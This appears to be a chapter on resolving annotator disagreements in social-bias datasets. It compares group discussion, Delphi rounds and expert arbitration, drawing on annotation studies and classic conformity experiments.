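Some annotators changed their minds about particular sentences. One sentence, in the style of a research paper, described an "atypical response" to fear in young autistic children. Annotators first labelled it implicitly ableist, but after the discussions they called it explicitly ableist because they had come to see "atypical" as implying that non-autistic people are the norm. The new label wasn't clearly better. The first codebook reserved "explicit" for slurs, violent language and harmful stereotypes, and the sentence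 contains no slur or violent language. The annotators had learned something about prejudice, but they may also have departed from the codebook's definition.

After changes like this, labels from before the discussion reflect an older understanding. The annotators asked to be able to revise their earlier answers. A team that allows this should keep the original labels and have annotators recheck all similar items, as the *ALTO* project did when it had earlier posts relabelled. Otherwise, two nearly identical posts could have different final labels because one was labelled before a meeting and the other after it.

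When annotators worked in groups, they felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" and tended to choose "unrelated" instead. Half of them had individually labelled certain sentences "ableist but not anti-autistic", but in groups they labelled those sentences "explicitly anti-autistic".

Rizvi doesn't establish why this happened. People may find it awkward to call a remark harmless in front of colleagues who belong to the group it mentions. The annotators may also have learned from those colleagues that the remark was worse than they had thought. With only six people, the result is only a warning, but a team could check for the same pattern by comparing how often annotators use each label alone and in a meeting. On the Danish joke, C might switch to "unclear" in a discussion without having changed their mind.

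More than half of the difficult sentences needed context that the annotators didn't have. In one, somebody had a bad "Autism Speaks race". Many autistic activists criticise the organisation Autism Speaks, but the annotators didn't know the event and couldn't tell whether the writer supported it. A discussion can reveal missing context, but the solution is to supply it. In a later dataset, Rizvi also showed annotators the surrounding sentences.

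### What the facilitator does

A facilitator has no vote in a typical discussion round, but many of the job's routine tasks can affect the outcome.

| Task | How it can affect the final label |
|---|---|
| Choosing which items to discuss | Items left off the agenda keep their existing labels |
| Deciding who speaks first | Later speakers may adjust their views to match |
| Asking for reasons | Only the dissenter may have to justify a label |
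| Explaining the codebook | One person's interpretation can become the rule |
| Deciding when the group has agreed | Silence may pass for agreement |
| Recording the outcome | A short summary can leave out remaining doubts |

The wording of a question can matter too. If the facilitator asks, "C, why did you see this differently?", the wording implies that the majority's answer is normal and C must defend an exception. The facilitator can request the same kind of evidence from A, B and C by asking, "Which words tell us whom the post is mocking?" This would also be more useful for the codebook, because the answer could help with other ironic posts.

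Facilitators can reduce their influence by letting the person with the minority label speak first, keeping their own opinion to themselves and asking everyone to write down a final label privately after the discussion. If C says "fine" in the meeting but still writes "not misogynistic", the team knows that C didn't really agree. Halpin's example of the medical illustrator who deferred to a more experienced researcher shows why it isn't enough to ask whether anyone objects.

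Deciding who should facilitate is harder. The researcher who led the meetings for Guest and colleagues knew exactly what each category was supposed to mean and could apply it consistently from week to week. But if annotators think a category is badly defined, its creator isn't a neutral facilitator. Guest and colleagues call this researcher an "expert facilitator" in one place and refer to an "expert adjudicator" in another. If a facilitator can reject a consensus because it doesn't fit the categories, the meeting comes close to expert arbitration.

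An outsider such as the Danish project's ethnographer has less reason to defend the codebook and may be better at drawing out how people understood a post. But an outsider may not know what the project needs from a category. Teams can divide the work, with one person leading the discussion and another answering questions about the codebook. They can also involve specialists earlier. Kukk, Petrelli and colleagues worked with experts from the social sciences and humanities to develop the annotation process for *BiaSWE*, a Swedish misogyny dataset.

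### The Delphi method

The best-known alternative to an open meeting is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed in the 1950s to collect forecasts from experts. Participants exchange their answers and reasons anonymously, in writing, over several rounds. Adapted to annotation, it could work like this:

1. Each annotator privately labels the disputed item and gives a reason.
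2. A coordinator collects the answers, removes the names and sends everyone a summary.
3. Each annotator reads the summary and privately keeps or changes their label, again with a reason.
4. The coordinator repeats steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing or the group reaches a set number of rounds.

For the Danish joke, A and B would read that someone thought the companies were the target, and C would read why others thought the post made fun of women. The reasons would be anonymous, so a senior annotator's view would carry no extra weight and a shy person could disagree without speaking up. People can also change their minds without embarrassment. The process can end without consensus, and the team could then record the remaining split.

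Anonymity is harder to preserve on a small panel. In a group of three who have worked together for months, A and B could probably guess that the dissent came from C. The summary can also put pressure on C if it gives the number of votes, since C would learn that the other two disagree. One solution is to circulate only the reasons, without the vote count, in the first round of feedback. Another is to include more annotators.

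Delphi rounds are held in writing, which is slower than talking. A misunderstanding that takes a minute to clear up in a meeting could take another full round, so using Delphi for thousands of posts would make little sense. A team could have annotators correct their own careless errors first, then use Delphi rounds for disputes in which seniority or embarrassment might affect the answer. The individual review by Bell and colleagues resembles one such round, except that annotators saw the majority label without the reasons for it.

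The coordinator still has some of a facilitator's influence, because they summarise the arguments. A summary that reduces C's argument to "thinks it is a joke" would be much less persuasive than one that explains how the wording mocks the companies. Passing on each annotator's reasons verbatim would avoid this, but would make the annotator easier to recognise on a small team.

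## Does discussion make labels more accurate, or only more alike?

Annotators who discuss their disagreements usually agree more afterwards. It is much harder to test whether their labels are also more accurate, because that requires items with known answers, which are rare in bias labeling. There seems to be no published controlled test of discussion on social-bias labels. The closest evidence comes from factual tasks, in which people who argued over their disagreements got more answers right.

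### A test with control groups

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, classify two kinds of text. Some judged whether product reviews were sarcastic. Others judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place, a task with official guidelines for borderline cases. The 316 workers in the main condition went through four stages, which started an hour apart:

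1. Each worker labelled ten texts alone, highlighted the words that supported each label and predicted whether other people would agree.
2. The system formed groups of three, with exactly one dissenter on each disputed text. Under invented names, all three had to explain their labels in a group chat.
3. Everyone read the chat and added at least one more comment. Each worker then privately chose a final label or the option "irresolvable".
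4. The workers saw one another's final answers and said why they thought the group had or hadn't settled the dispute.

There were also two small control groups. In one, 26 workers saw how the others had voted and could change their labels, but couldn't discuss them. In the other, 24 workers simply looked at the texts again.

On the 25 sentences with known answers, workers who had discussed their disagreements scored higher than workers had at the first stage, and higher than either control group. The control groups' scores did not differ detectably from the first-stage scores. Seeing the sentences again and learning that others disagreed apparently did little, so the improvement probably came from what people wrote to one another.

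The evidence is weaker than the figure of 316 workers suggests, because the accuracy comparison uses only about 119 individual scores across all the conditions and leaves out every answer that a worker changed to "irresolvable". If workers chose that option mainly for the hardest sentences, their average score would have risen even if nobody had learned anything. There is also no accuracy result for sarcasm, which is more like the Danish joke.

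### Disputes that groups couldn't settle

Schaekermann and colleagues counted a dispute between two labels as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same one. To learn what prevented resolution, they had up to 16 separate groups discuss each of the most ambiguous texts. The table gives their main results as odds, with other factors held equal.

| Group | Compared with | Odds of resolving the dispute |
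|---|---|---|
| Everyone says the answer depends on personal taste | Nobody says so | About one-ninth |
| Everyone blames an unclear definition | Nobody does | Just under a quarter |
| Everyone blames contradictory evidence in the text | Nobody does | Just under a quarter |
| Two against one | One against one | About half |

Workers gave these reasons when they chose their final labels, so some may have called a text subjective because the discussion had already failed. Still, the same three problems are common in bias labelling. Annotators would probably leave many bias disputes open if they were free to. When a group blames the definition, it has at least found a problem the team can fix.

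Groups were also less likely to agree when all members wrote similar amounts, and less likely to be right when they did agree. This is surprising, since facilitators usually try to give everyone a fair share of the time. One possible explanation is that an easy dispute ends as soon as one person cites the right rule, while everyone contributes to a hard one. Groups were also wrong more often when members thought the text needed expertise.

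### Did groups simply follow the majority?

Schaekermann and colleagues also looked for groupthink, the tendency to go along with the group. In 136 cases that began with two workers against one, the group settled on the majority's label about half the time (either 63 or 73 cases, judging by their test statistic). They conclude that their procedure discourages groupthink.

This is weak evidence, because the other half includes disputes that ended without agreement as well as those the dissenter won. Suppose that out of 100 groups, 50 adopt the majority's label, 45 fail to agree and five adopt the dissenter's label. The majority would then have prevailed in only half the groups, but ten times as often as the dissenter.

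If annotators think independently, how often their discussion upholds the majority should depend on how often the majority is right, so there is no reason to expect an even split. If the majority is right about 80% of the texts, a good discussion should uphold it about 80% of the time. If it is right about only 30%, upholding it half the time would suggest a good deal of conformity.

The payment scheme may have encouraged conformity as well. Workers could expect a 50-cent bonus for each dispute in which everyone in the group chose the correct answer, so a dissenter who didn't expect to persuade the others could earn the bonus only by joining them. But invented names, private final votes and permission to disagree at the end probably protected dissenters, and bias projects could copy these features.

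### One counterargument or a conversation?

Annotators can exchange arguments without meeting. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) gave workers three small tasks: answer a question, justify the answer, and reconsider it after reading someone else's argument for the opposite answer. The question was whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. Under the guidelines, holding national office in a country counted as having lived there, but merely working in a place did not.

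The 116 workers who answered, gave reasons and then reconsidered were right 71% of the time, compared with 59% for 51 workers who only answered. But the first group had already reached 66% before reconsidering. More than half of the gain therefore seems to come from having to give reasons, although Drapeau and colleagues couldn't rule out that better workers had stayed to the end. A bias project could try this with little extra work by asking annotators for a one-sentence reason.

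Counterarguments can also do harm. In an early prototype, almost as many workers gave up a correct answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong answer because of a good one. Drapeau and colleagues later wrote some counterarguments themselves. Workers changed their answers 46% of the time after reading these, compared with 20% after reading other workers' arguments, but the changes were no more likely to lead to the correct answer. A persuasive facilitator could likewise change many labels without making each change more likely to be correct.

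To reduce this problem, Drapeau and colleagues selected workers whose justifications scored as more complex than average on a readability formula. With these workers, the full system reached 84% accuracy. Majority vote reached 58%, and a method based on Dawid and Skene's reached 64%, because on some questions most workers were wrong and extra votes didn't help. The filter would be risky for bias labels because it favours people who write long, formal sentences, and they may not be the ones who know a slur or a dialect.

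Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, replaced the ready-made counterargument with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. In training, workers learned short, easily cited names for the rules and practiced telling good justifications from bad ones. They answered all the questions alone before the chats began. Either partner could end a chat, and a worker could then argue about the same question with someone else. The comparison group used a version of MicroTalk.

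| | Reading a counterargument | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 38, in three batches |
| Gain in accuracy | 6.8 points | 16.7 points |
| Average number per worker | 16.8 | 7.7 |
| Average time for each | 14 seconds | 225 seconds |

In a chat, people can respond to their partner's actual reason. On the Danish joke, A might get a ready-made argument that the companies are the target, even though A already knows this and objects to the joke anyway. C would find that out in a chat. Chen and colleagues read 147 of the chats and attributed 79% of the changed answers to a convincing argument and 18% to a better understanding of the rules.

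The chats took each worker an average of about 29 minutes in total, compared with four minutes for the counterarguments, partly because people had to wait for replies. Some later systems avoid the wait by using a language model as the partner. Chen and colleagues recommend argument only for difficult, important items, such as those in a test set. For ordinary training data, they suggest that a larger number of less accurate labels may be better value.

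In a second experiment, 12 workers solved word puzzles with about seven to ten possible answers. Their accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after live chats, but there was no comparison group. Chen and colleagues had designed each puzzle to have one best answer and checked that expert testers accepted it. Few disputes about bias have an answer that everyone accepts once it is explained.

Workers didn't clearly improve at the task. Those who had argued scored 73.9% on new relation questions that they answered alone, compared with 66.7% for those who had done neither exercise, but the difference could be due to chance. This matters for projects such as the Danish one, where annotators held discussions early on and then labelled most posts alone.

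### Too many sentences with the same answer

The accuracy results from these three studies are less independent than they appear. Drapeau and colleagues used 20 difficult sentences, and the correct answer to all of them was "yes". Anything that made workers more likely to answer yes would have raised their scores, even if they understood the rules no better. Chen and colleagues drew most of their 23 relation questions from the same 20 sentences, and Schaekermann and colleagues took theirs from Drapeau and colleagues' dataset.

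A test on bias labels would need both biased and harmless posts. If discussion makes annotators more willing to label posts sexist, they will catch more sexism but also mislabel more harmless posts, and those mistakes would not show up in a test set with only sexist posts.

### Rewarding agreement instead of accuracy

*On the Relation Between Assessor's Agreement and Accuracy in Gamified Relevance Assessment*, by Megorskaya, Kukushkin and Serdyukov, avoids this problem and uses a more subjective task. In a game, 98 people rated how relevant web pages were to a search, using six grades. Volunteers with expertise in each topic had already rated the same 192 pages, giving a reference independent of the players.

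In each of eight rounds, two players rated three pages separately and then discussed their differences. If they couldn't agree, another player acted as referee and decided. The researchers split the players into six groups and varied the rules.

| Group | Correct before discussion | Correct in the end | Pages sent to a referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners in pairs | 43.5% | 53.6% | 21% |
| Beginners told only to maximise agreement | 45.3% | 49.0% | 6% |
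| Beginners who couldn't discuss | 42.4% | 42.4% | None |
| Experienced assessors in pairs | 51.6% | 54.2% | 15% |
| Beginners in threes | 45.4% | 53.3% | 3% |
| Beginners with experienced moderators as referees | 41.9% | 51.6% | 36% |

For beginners under the standard rules, discussion and refereeing together added ten percentage points. The second group gained less than four points, which may have been due to chance. Its players knew only that they should match their partners, and two of them were secretly encouraging the rest to give every page the same grade. The group rarely called a referee, and some players later admitted trying to guess their partner's rating instead of looking for the right one.

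The experiment can't separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the two instigators. Even so, its results are a good reason not to pay or rank annotators by their agreement scores, because an annotator who wants a high kappa has little incentive to defend a minority label, even a correct one.

Before any discussion, the experienced assessors gave the same rating as their partners on 61.5% of pages, compared with 47.9% for the beginners in pairs. Shared training had made the experienced assessors rate more alike, but their final labels were hardly more accurate than the beginners' when measured against the topic experts' labels.

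Megorskaya and colleagues' figures offer little support for their claim that communication also helps assessors learn. When they worked alone, beginners who could never discuss a page were right 42.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for those who discussed their disagreements every round. As in the *Cicero* experiment, discussion seems to have improved the disputed labels more than it improved the assessors' skill, although eight rounds may be too few for much learning.

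The no-discussion group was also a weak baseline, because when two players disagreed, the researchers chose between their ratings at random. Most bias projects would at least take a majority vote among three people, but this study didn't compare discussion with voting.

### More agreement without a right answer

On tasks closer to bias labelling, researchers have mostly measured agreement. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had annotators rate 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity, a broader category than social bias. Each annotator marked a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single score. A wide range meant the annotator was unsure, and ranges with little overlap meant annotators disagreed.

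Small groups discussed comments that their members had rated differently and wrote a guideline for similar cases. Chen and Zhang added five of these guidelines to the instructions for 25 new annotators.

The guidelines helped only a little. Disagreement fell by 11.2% on the five comments that had caused the most disagreement, but across all 50 comments the guidelines had no significant effect, and average disagreement rose slightly. Some of the guidelines were narrow, and others used words such as "condescending" that people can interpret differently.

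Chen and Zhang didn't measure accuracy, and lower disagreement doesn't show that labels became more accurate. One guideline read, "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." If a comment calls for a law to bar a religious group from public office, annotators who follow this guideline may all label it harmless. They would disagree less than before, but the label would be worse for a project on religious prejudice.

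Showing annotators the comment being replied to reduced their individual uncertainty by 25.7% on the most ambiguous tenth of comments, while the guidelines had no significant effect on that uncertainty. A team should therefore find out whether its annotators are unsure or disagree with each other before it schedules a meeting.

Luo, Peterson and colleagues (2025) report a much larger rise in agreement in *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection*. They labelled a sentence from a review of a scientific paper as toxic if, for example, it attacked the author or criticised without being constructive. Three senior researchers began by labelling 50 sentences. The two who agreed most then labelled 300 more, discussed their differences and could change their labels. Their kappa rose from 0.60 to 0.92.

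The second figure doesn't measure reliability, because no agreement reached through discussion does. The team had also picked these two people because they already thought alike, and nobody outside the discussion checked their answers. The 0.92 is also doubtful, because the two ended up agreeing on 277 of the 300 sentences (92.3%), which would give a kappa of about 0.84. The reported figure may be raw agreement.

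Luo and colleagues left the other 23 sentences out of the test set. This makes the remaining labels look cleaner, but nobody can use the set to see how models handle the hardest cases. The discussion did produce a rule that the team could test on new annotators. A sentence counts as assertive, not toxic, if it strengthens a criticism with a word such as "any" that isn't on the list of emotive expressions.

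Even when discussion brings experts to complete agreement, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the labels became more accurate or only more alike. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues asked three certified sleep technologists to assign 30-second stretches of medical recordings to stages of sleep. The technologists disagreed on 29% of the stretches and met in person to discuss 30 of them. They had no time limit and could call a case irresolvable, but all 30 discussions ended in unanimous agreement.

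Two of the technologists' original labels matched the final labels fairly well, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.50. The third technologist's kappa was 0.02, about the level expected by chance. This person may have been wrong about most of the disputed stretches, or may have given way to the other two. Without known answers, it is impossible to tell which from the final labels.

### How groups go wrong

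Psychologists have found several ways a discussion can lead people to the wrong answer. Their classic experiments didn't involve annotation, so they show what could happen when annotators discuss bias labels, but not how often it happens.

Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes experiments on conformity. Participants said aloud which of three lines was the same length as another line. Everyone else in the room was secretly working for Asch, and in certain rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time, but those who faced the unanimous group gave the wrong answer in about 37% of these rounds.

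In Asch's experiment, a single opponent had almost no effect, but subjects gave wrong answers 13.6% of the time against two opponents and 31.8% against three. One ally who gave the right answer cut errors to about a quarter of their previous rate. On a panel of three, C faces two opponents and has no ally. The pressure on C could well be greater than on Asch's subjects, since the meaning of a joke is harder to check than the length of a line. If C discusses the joke with A alone, as in *Cicero*, C faces no majority.

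Groups also tend to neglect what only one member knows. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member saw only some of that candidate's strengths. These groups still had all the facts between them, but fewer than a quarter chose the best candidate. Stasser and Titus concluded that discussions tend to centre on facts that members already share and facts that support the choice they prefer.

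The Danish "seat belt" hashtag could cause the same problem. If only one annotator knows what it means, the others may spend the meeting discussing the post's tone, which everyone can see. Before anyone mentions a label, a facilitator could ask whether anybody recognises a name, phrase or event in the post.

Discussion can also make a group's existing tendency more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. In *Discussion Effects on Racial Attitudes*, David Myers and George Bishop (1970) grouped secondary school students by level of racial prejudice and had them discuss racial issues. The gap between the more and less prejudiced groups grew. In the same way, a panel that already sees little harm in sexist jokes could become even more lenient after a meeting. Its members would probably agree more than before, so the agreement figures would make the change look like an improvement.

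A varied panel reduces this danger, as does someone from outside the group. In the Myanmar project described in *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, annotators worked in pairs, and each pair met the training facilitator after labelling a batch. These meetings were meant to catch pairs that agreed with each other but were consistently wrong.

Knowing a partner's politics may make discussion less useful. In an experiment reported in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026), pairs judged whether social media posts were misleading, and working together helped less when partners could see each other's political identities. Posts about sexism and racism often divide people politically too, which is another reason to use invented names.

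The rules of the meeting can add to the pressure. Schaekermann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict changed their minds more often and were more confident in the result. They also cite a finding that time limits tended to reduce the number of arguments and polarise the discussion. A team that must agree on labels for 50 disputed posts in an hour works under both conditions.

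### When a minority persuades the majority

A minority can also influence a majority. Serge Moscovici and colleagues (1969), in *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority in a Color Perception Task*, showed blue slides to groups of six, two of whom were working for the researchers. When these two called every slide green, the other four said "green" in 8.4% of their answers. When the two called only two-thirds of the slides green, the other four said "green" in 1.25% of their answers.

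Consistency therefore helps a minority, but the effect was small, and each group had two dissenters, whereas a panel of three has only one. C would probably be more persuasive about the Danish joke if C had interpreted similar jokes the same way and another annotator agreed.

But the consistent minority in Moscovici's experiment was wrong, since the slides were blue. An annotator who firmly believes that wives owe their husbands obedience could win colleagues over by repeating that view at every meeting. A team can guard against this by recording who changed their label and why, and by having an independent panel check a sample of the posts whose labels changed.

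## When should an outside expert decide?

A team that can't settle a dispute by voting or discussion can hand it to an expert. This makes sense only if the expert knows something relevant to the dispute that the annotators don't.

### Four roles for an expert

Papers use phrases such as "expert-annotated" for projects that gave experts quite different jobs.

| Role | What the expert does | What happens to the annotators' labels |
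|---|---|---|
| Codebook writer | Defines the categories and supplies rules and examples | They stand, but the expert's definitions influence all of them |
| Annotator | Labels every item | The experts are the annotators, and may disagree with one another |
| Facilitator | Leads the discussion of disputed items | Annotators decide whether to change them |
| Arbitrator | Decides disputed items | The expert's label replaces them on those items |

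In *Biasly*, Sheppard, Richter and colleagues (2024) used experts to write the codebook, annotate and facilitate discussion, but had no arbitrator. Ten annotators who had studied linguistics or gender studies labelled 10,000 short passages of film subtitles for misogyny. The project's own specialists led discussions during the pilot rounds and then finalised the guidelines. Three annotators labelled each passage and didn't have to agree, since one "yes" made the final label "misogynistic".

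In *Hollywood Identity Bias Dataset* (Singh, Roy and colleagues, 2022), two annotators with expertise in American history, culture and politics labelled the dialogue of 35 film scripts for prejudice and stereotypes. A group of three experts then checked every label, including those on which the annotators had agreed. An arbitrator normally sees only disputed items, and so would miss a mistake that all the annotators share.

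### What kind of expert?

The right expert depends on what the annotators are missing.

| Kind of expertise | A question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Social science | Does a compliment that treats women as fragile count as sexism under the research definition? |
| Language and subculture | What does the Danish "seat belt" hashtag refer to? |
| Lived experience | When do people make this remark to women, and what is it like to hear it? |

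For the Danish joke, a social scientist could explain how the codebook's definition of misogyny applies to jokes about hiring. Someone who follows the page where the joke appeared might know that its posts usually mock employers. A woman whom employers have rejected could describe how people use such jokes. But none of them can tell what the author meant without more context.

An expert with a general qualification may lack the knowledge needed to label a particular post. Singh and colleagues chose two annotators for their knowledge of American history and culture, yet the pair's kappa was only 0.44 on whether a line contained a stereotype. They suggest the annotators may have lacked historical knowledge about some of the communities in the films.

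### Arbitration in the East Asian prejudice dataset

Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media*, used arbitration on a large scale. They collected 20,000 tweets from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and sorted them into five categories: hostility towards East Asian people, governments or other targets; criticism that stops short of abuse; counter speech; discussion of prejudice; and neutral. The procedure had three steps:

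1. Two annotators from a trained team of 26 labelled each tweet separately.
2. If they chose different categories, one of two experts read the tweet and both labels, then made the final decision. The expert could choose a category that neither annotator had picked.
3. If the annotators agreed, their label became final without expert review.

The experts were final-year PhD students who studied extreme political behaviour and had three months' experience labelling hate speech. They had also developed the codebook.

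The annotators disagreed on 4,478 tweets (22%). This is how the experts' decisions on those tweets compare with the annotators' labels:

| Category | Annotators' labels | Experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 34% | 29% |
| Hostility | 31.6% | 35% |
| The other three together | 34.4% | 36% |

The totals changed little, but they don't show how often the experts upheld a particular label. The two labels on a disputed tweet always differ, so at most one could be "hostility", and about 2,830 disputed tweets had that label. Vidgen and colleagues' breakdown of the hostile tweets implies that the experts upheld it on 1,454 of them, or 51%. About 3,045 disputed tweets had a "neutral" label, which the experts kept on at most 43%. When only one annotator had noticed something in a tweet, the experts leaned towards that annotator over the one who had chosen "neutral".

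The experts labelled 1,559 tweets as hostile, including some that neither annotator had called hostile. The 1,559 make up 40% of the hostile tweets in the finished dataset, so a model trained on the data learns much of what "hostility" means from the judgement of two experts.

Many disputes were about whether a statement was hostility or criticism. Agreement (kappa) was 0.64 for "neutral" and 0.53 for "hostility", but only 0.27 for "criticism". Under the codebook, a statement that the Chinese Communist Party hid information about the virus is criticism. "It's just like the CCP to hide information relevant to coronavirus" is hostility, because it makes a claim about the party's character. People who wrote that rule can probably apply it more consistently than annotators who learned it from the codebook.

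### When the expert picks a third answer

In 347 cases (7.7% of the disputes), the expert chose a category that neither annotator had selected. The expert labelled about 137 of these tweets "criticism" and 105 "hostility". Most commonly, one annotator had chosen "hostility" and the other "neutral", and the expert chose "criticism".

Vidgen and colleagues take these cases as evidence that even well-trained annotators can make poor decisions about ambiguous content, and that projects need expert arbitration. They may be right, since no procedure that only picks one of the existing labels could have produced "criticism" here. However, criticism also lies between the other two categories, so an expert who sees one vote for each may choose it as a compromise. If the experts had labelled the same tweets without seeing the votes, we could tell whether "criticism" was their own reading.

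The third answers also left a gap in the data. Annotators recorded whether a tweet contained threats or dehumanising language only if they had labelled it hostile, and the experts didn't record this at all. The 105 tweets that only an expert considered hostile therefore lack these details. In a layered scheme such as the Danish one, an arbitrator who changes an early answer should complete the later layers too.

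Some wrong labels remained after arbitration. Vidgen and colleagues examined 340 tweets on which their best model had disagreed with the final label and decided that the label was probably wrong in 58 (17%). The rate in the whole dataset is likely to be much lower, because wrong labels are more common among a model's apparent errors. Still, the experts never reviewed the 15,522 tweets on which both annotators agreed.

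### Arbitration in EDOS

Two annotators who disagree are always tied, but a team with three, as in the EDOS sexism dataset, has to decide when a majority is good enough. Kirk and colleagues let two votes out of three settle a comment's category or type, but sent every split vote on whether it was sexist to an expert. Being stricter about the yes-or-no question makes sense because an error there makes the later labels wrong or removes them. The rule can also leave the expert with more than that question to decide. If one annotator says "sexist", two say "not sexist" and the expert sides with the one, only that annotator has chosen a category, so the expert has to decide the category and type as well.

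The expert team consisted of two of the paper's authors and two of the most experienced annotators. They had much the same training as the people whose disputes they settled, so their decisions were closer to a second opinion from senior colleagues than to an outsider's ruling. A team that uses its own annotators as arbitrators should make sure that nobody arbitrates a comment they have already labelled.

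Two of the authors later inspected 100 test comments that all ten of the best competing systems had got wrong. They concluded that 24 of the final labels were mistaken, although nine of these might be correct given more context or a slightly different reading of the guidelines. For example, "This woman is just stupid" was wrongly labelled "sexist", though it insults a particular woman without referring to her gender. These comments were unusually difficult, so the error rate should be lower elsewhere.

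### Do experts label better?

Zeerak Waseem's *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016) compared amateur annotators from a crowdsourcing site with expert annotators, who were feminist and anti-racist activists. The amateurs were more likely to label tweets as hate speech. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites the study as an example of systematic disagreement between groups. But when the amateurs all agreed, their labels were fairly close to the experts'. Waseem therefore suggested that experts could concentrate on the tweets the amateurs disagreed on.

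This is a good argument for having experts arbitrate rather than label everything, though it depends on accepting the experts' standard. The experts used tests from *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016), which based its criteria on critical race theory, a body of academic work on how racism operates through laws and institutions. Agreement with the experts' labels is therefore partly agreement with those criteria.

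Kirk and colleagues tested crowdworkers and trained annotators on 200 comments that already had reference labels. Seven crowdworkers labelled each comment. The trained annotators were the 19 women who later labelled the dataset.

| Majority label matches the reference | Crowdworkers | Trained annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not | 96% of sexist comments, 4% of the others | 96% of all comments |
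| Four categories | 28% | 84% |
| 11 types | 14% | 72% |

The crowd's majority labelled about 96% of the comments sexist, whether or not they were, so its votes carried almost no information. Such an extreme result suggests that the crowdworkers misunderstood the task, rather than that they knew slightly less about sexism. The comparison also favours the trained group, because Kirk and colleagues hired only people who had passed a screening test on what were apparently the same 200 comments.

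Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, report a larger comparison, but on media bias, meaning slanted wording in news reports. Eight "experts" labelled 1,700 sentences that crowdworkers had labelled for an earlier dataset. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.39 among the experts and 0.21 among the crowdworkers. A majority of the experts labelled 44% of the sentences biased, compared with 60% for the crowdworkers.

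These experts were master's students with at least six months' experience in the subject. Spinde and colleagues gave them much longer instructions than the crowdworkers had received and discussed their labels with them weekly for the first three weeks. They kept labels only if the annotator could explain them, and discarded one annotator's work for this reason. The longer instructions, the discussions and the screening could each have raised agreement, and all three are possible without an outside expert. The higher alpha also doesn't show that the experts' labels were more accurate, because the study had no independent reference to check them against.

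### What community members could see

Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, provide the clearest evidence that background knowledge can change a label. They had 1,851 tweets with images from young people connected to gangs in Chicago labelled for aggression, loss and substance use. The annotators were two Black Chicagoans (a community member and a violence-prevention outreach worker) and two extensively trained social work students (one Black and one white). None of these labels concerns social bias, but the task, like labelling social bias, depended on coded language and local context.

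| | Students | Community experts |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets each person labelled aggressive | 2.9% and 4.8% | 13.4% and 20.3% |
| Correlation between the two people's labels for aggression | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Correlation between the two people's labels for loss | 0.82 | 0.66 |

In about 95% of the disagreements about aggression, the community experts saw aggression and the students did not. Hand gestures were a major reason. The groups disagreed on 19% of all the tweets, but on 42% of those that showed a gesture. The community experts knew that "throwing up" a gang's sign signals membership, while "throwing down" the sign insults the gang. The students didn't label tweets with gestures as aggressive any more often than other tweets, so adding more students would probably not have revealed the problem.

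Other examples came from interviews. One community expert recognised a handmade card as the kind prisoners send, which helped explain why the tweet was about loss. Both experts recognised the faces in a drawing as local rappers who had been killed. Anyone can check facts like these once somebody points them out.

Patton and colleagues also suggest that the community experts and the students feared different mistakes. If the community experts missed a threat, someone they knew could die, which may have made them quicker to label a tweet aggressive. The students may have held back because they didn't want to reinforce stereotypes about Black communities. If so, the groups disagreed partly because they had different thresholds for calling a tweet aggressive, and knowledge of gestures can't settle which threshold is right. But when they disagreed about substance use in a tweet that showed a joint,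 the students had nearly always applied the label, so the community experts weren't simply readier to apply every label.

The study had no reference answers, and the community experts said they had sometimes clicked the wrong label. Patton and colleagues wanted to learn how the community understood aggression, so they didn't give the experts a definition. This approach suits a project that is still writing its codebook. A prescriptive project would have to combine the experts' knowledge of what a gesture means with a shared rule about what counts as aggression.

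### How good does an arbitrator have to be?

Suppose three annotators each label 80% of posts correctly and make errors independently. They disagree on 48% of the posts, and the majority is right on 80% of those. An arbitrator who is right on 90% of the disputed posts would raise overall accuracy from 89.6% to 94.4%. One who is right on only 70% would lower it to 84.8%.

An expert arbitrator has to be more accurate than the majority vote on the disputed posts, which are usually the hardest, so the expert's average accuracy across all posts isn't enough to justify using one. If a team has only two annotators per post, the expert has to be more accurate than a third ordinary annotator, who could break the ties instead.

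### The case for arbitration

Some disputes concern ideas with a history of research. An annotator may reasonably read "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" as a compliment. A specialist will recognise benevolent sexism, which social psychologists have studied in detail. Kirk and colleagues review earlier labelling schemes and mention one that uses a theory of benevolent sexism to distinguish paternalism, gender differentiation and heterosexuality. Few people without training would guess what "heterosexuality" means as a type of sexism. Kirk and colleagues also list neosexism among the category names that come from social science.

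A good codebook can pass on much of this knowledge. If it explains benevolent sexism and gives examples, annotators don't need a specialist every time they see a similar compliment. Arbitration is most useful for posts that the codebook doesn't cover, and each decision can become a new entry.

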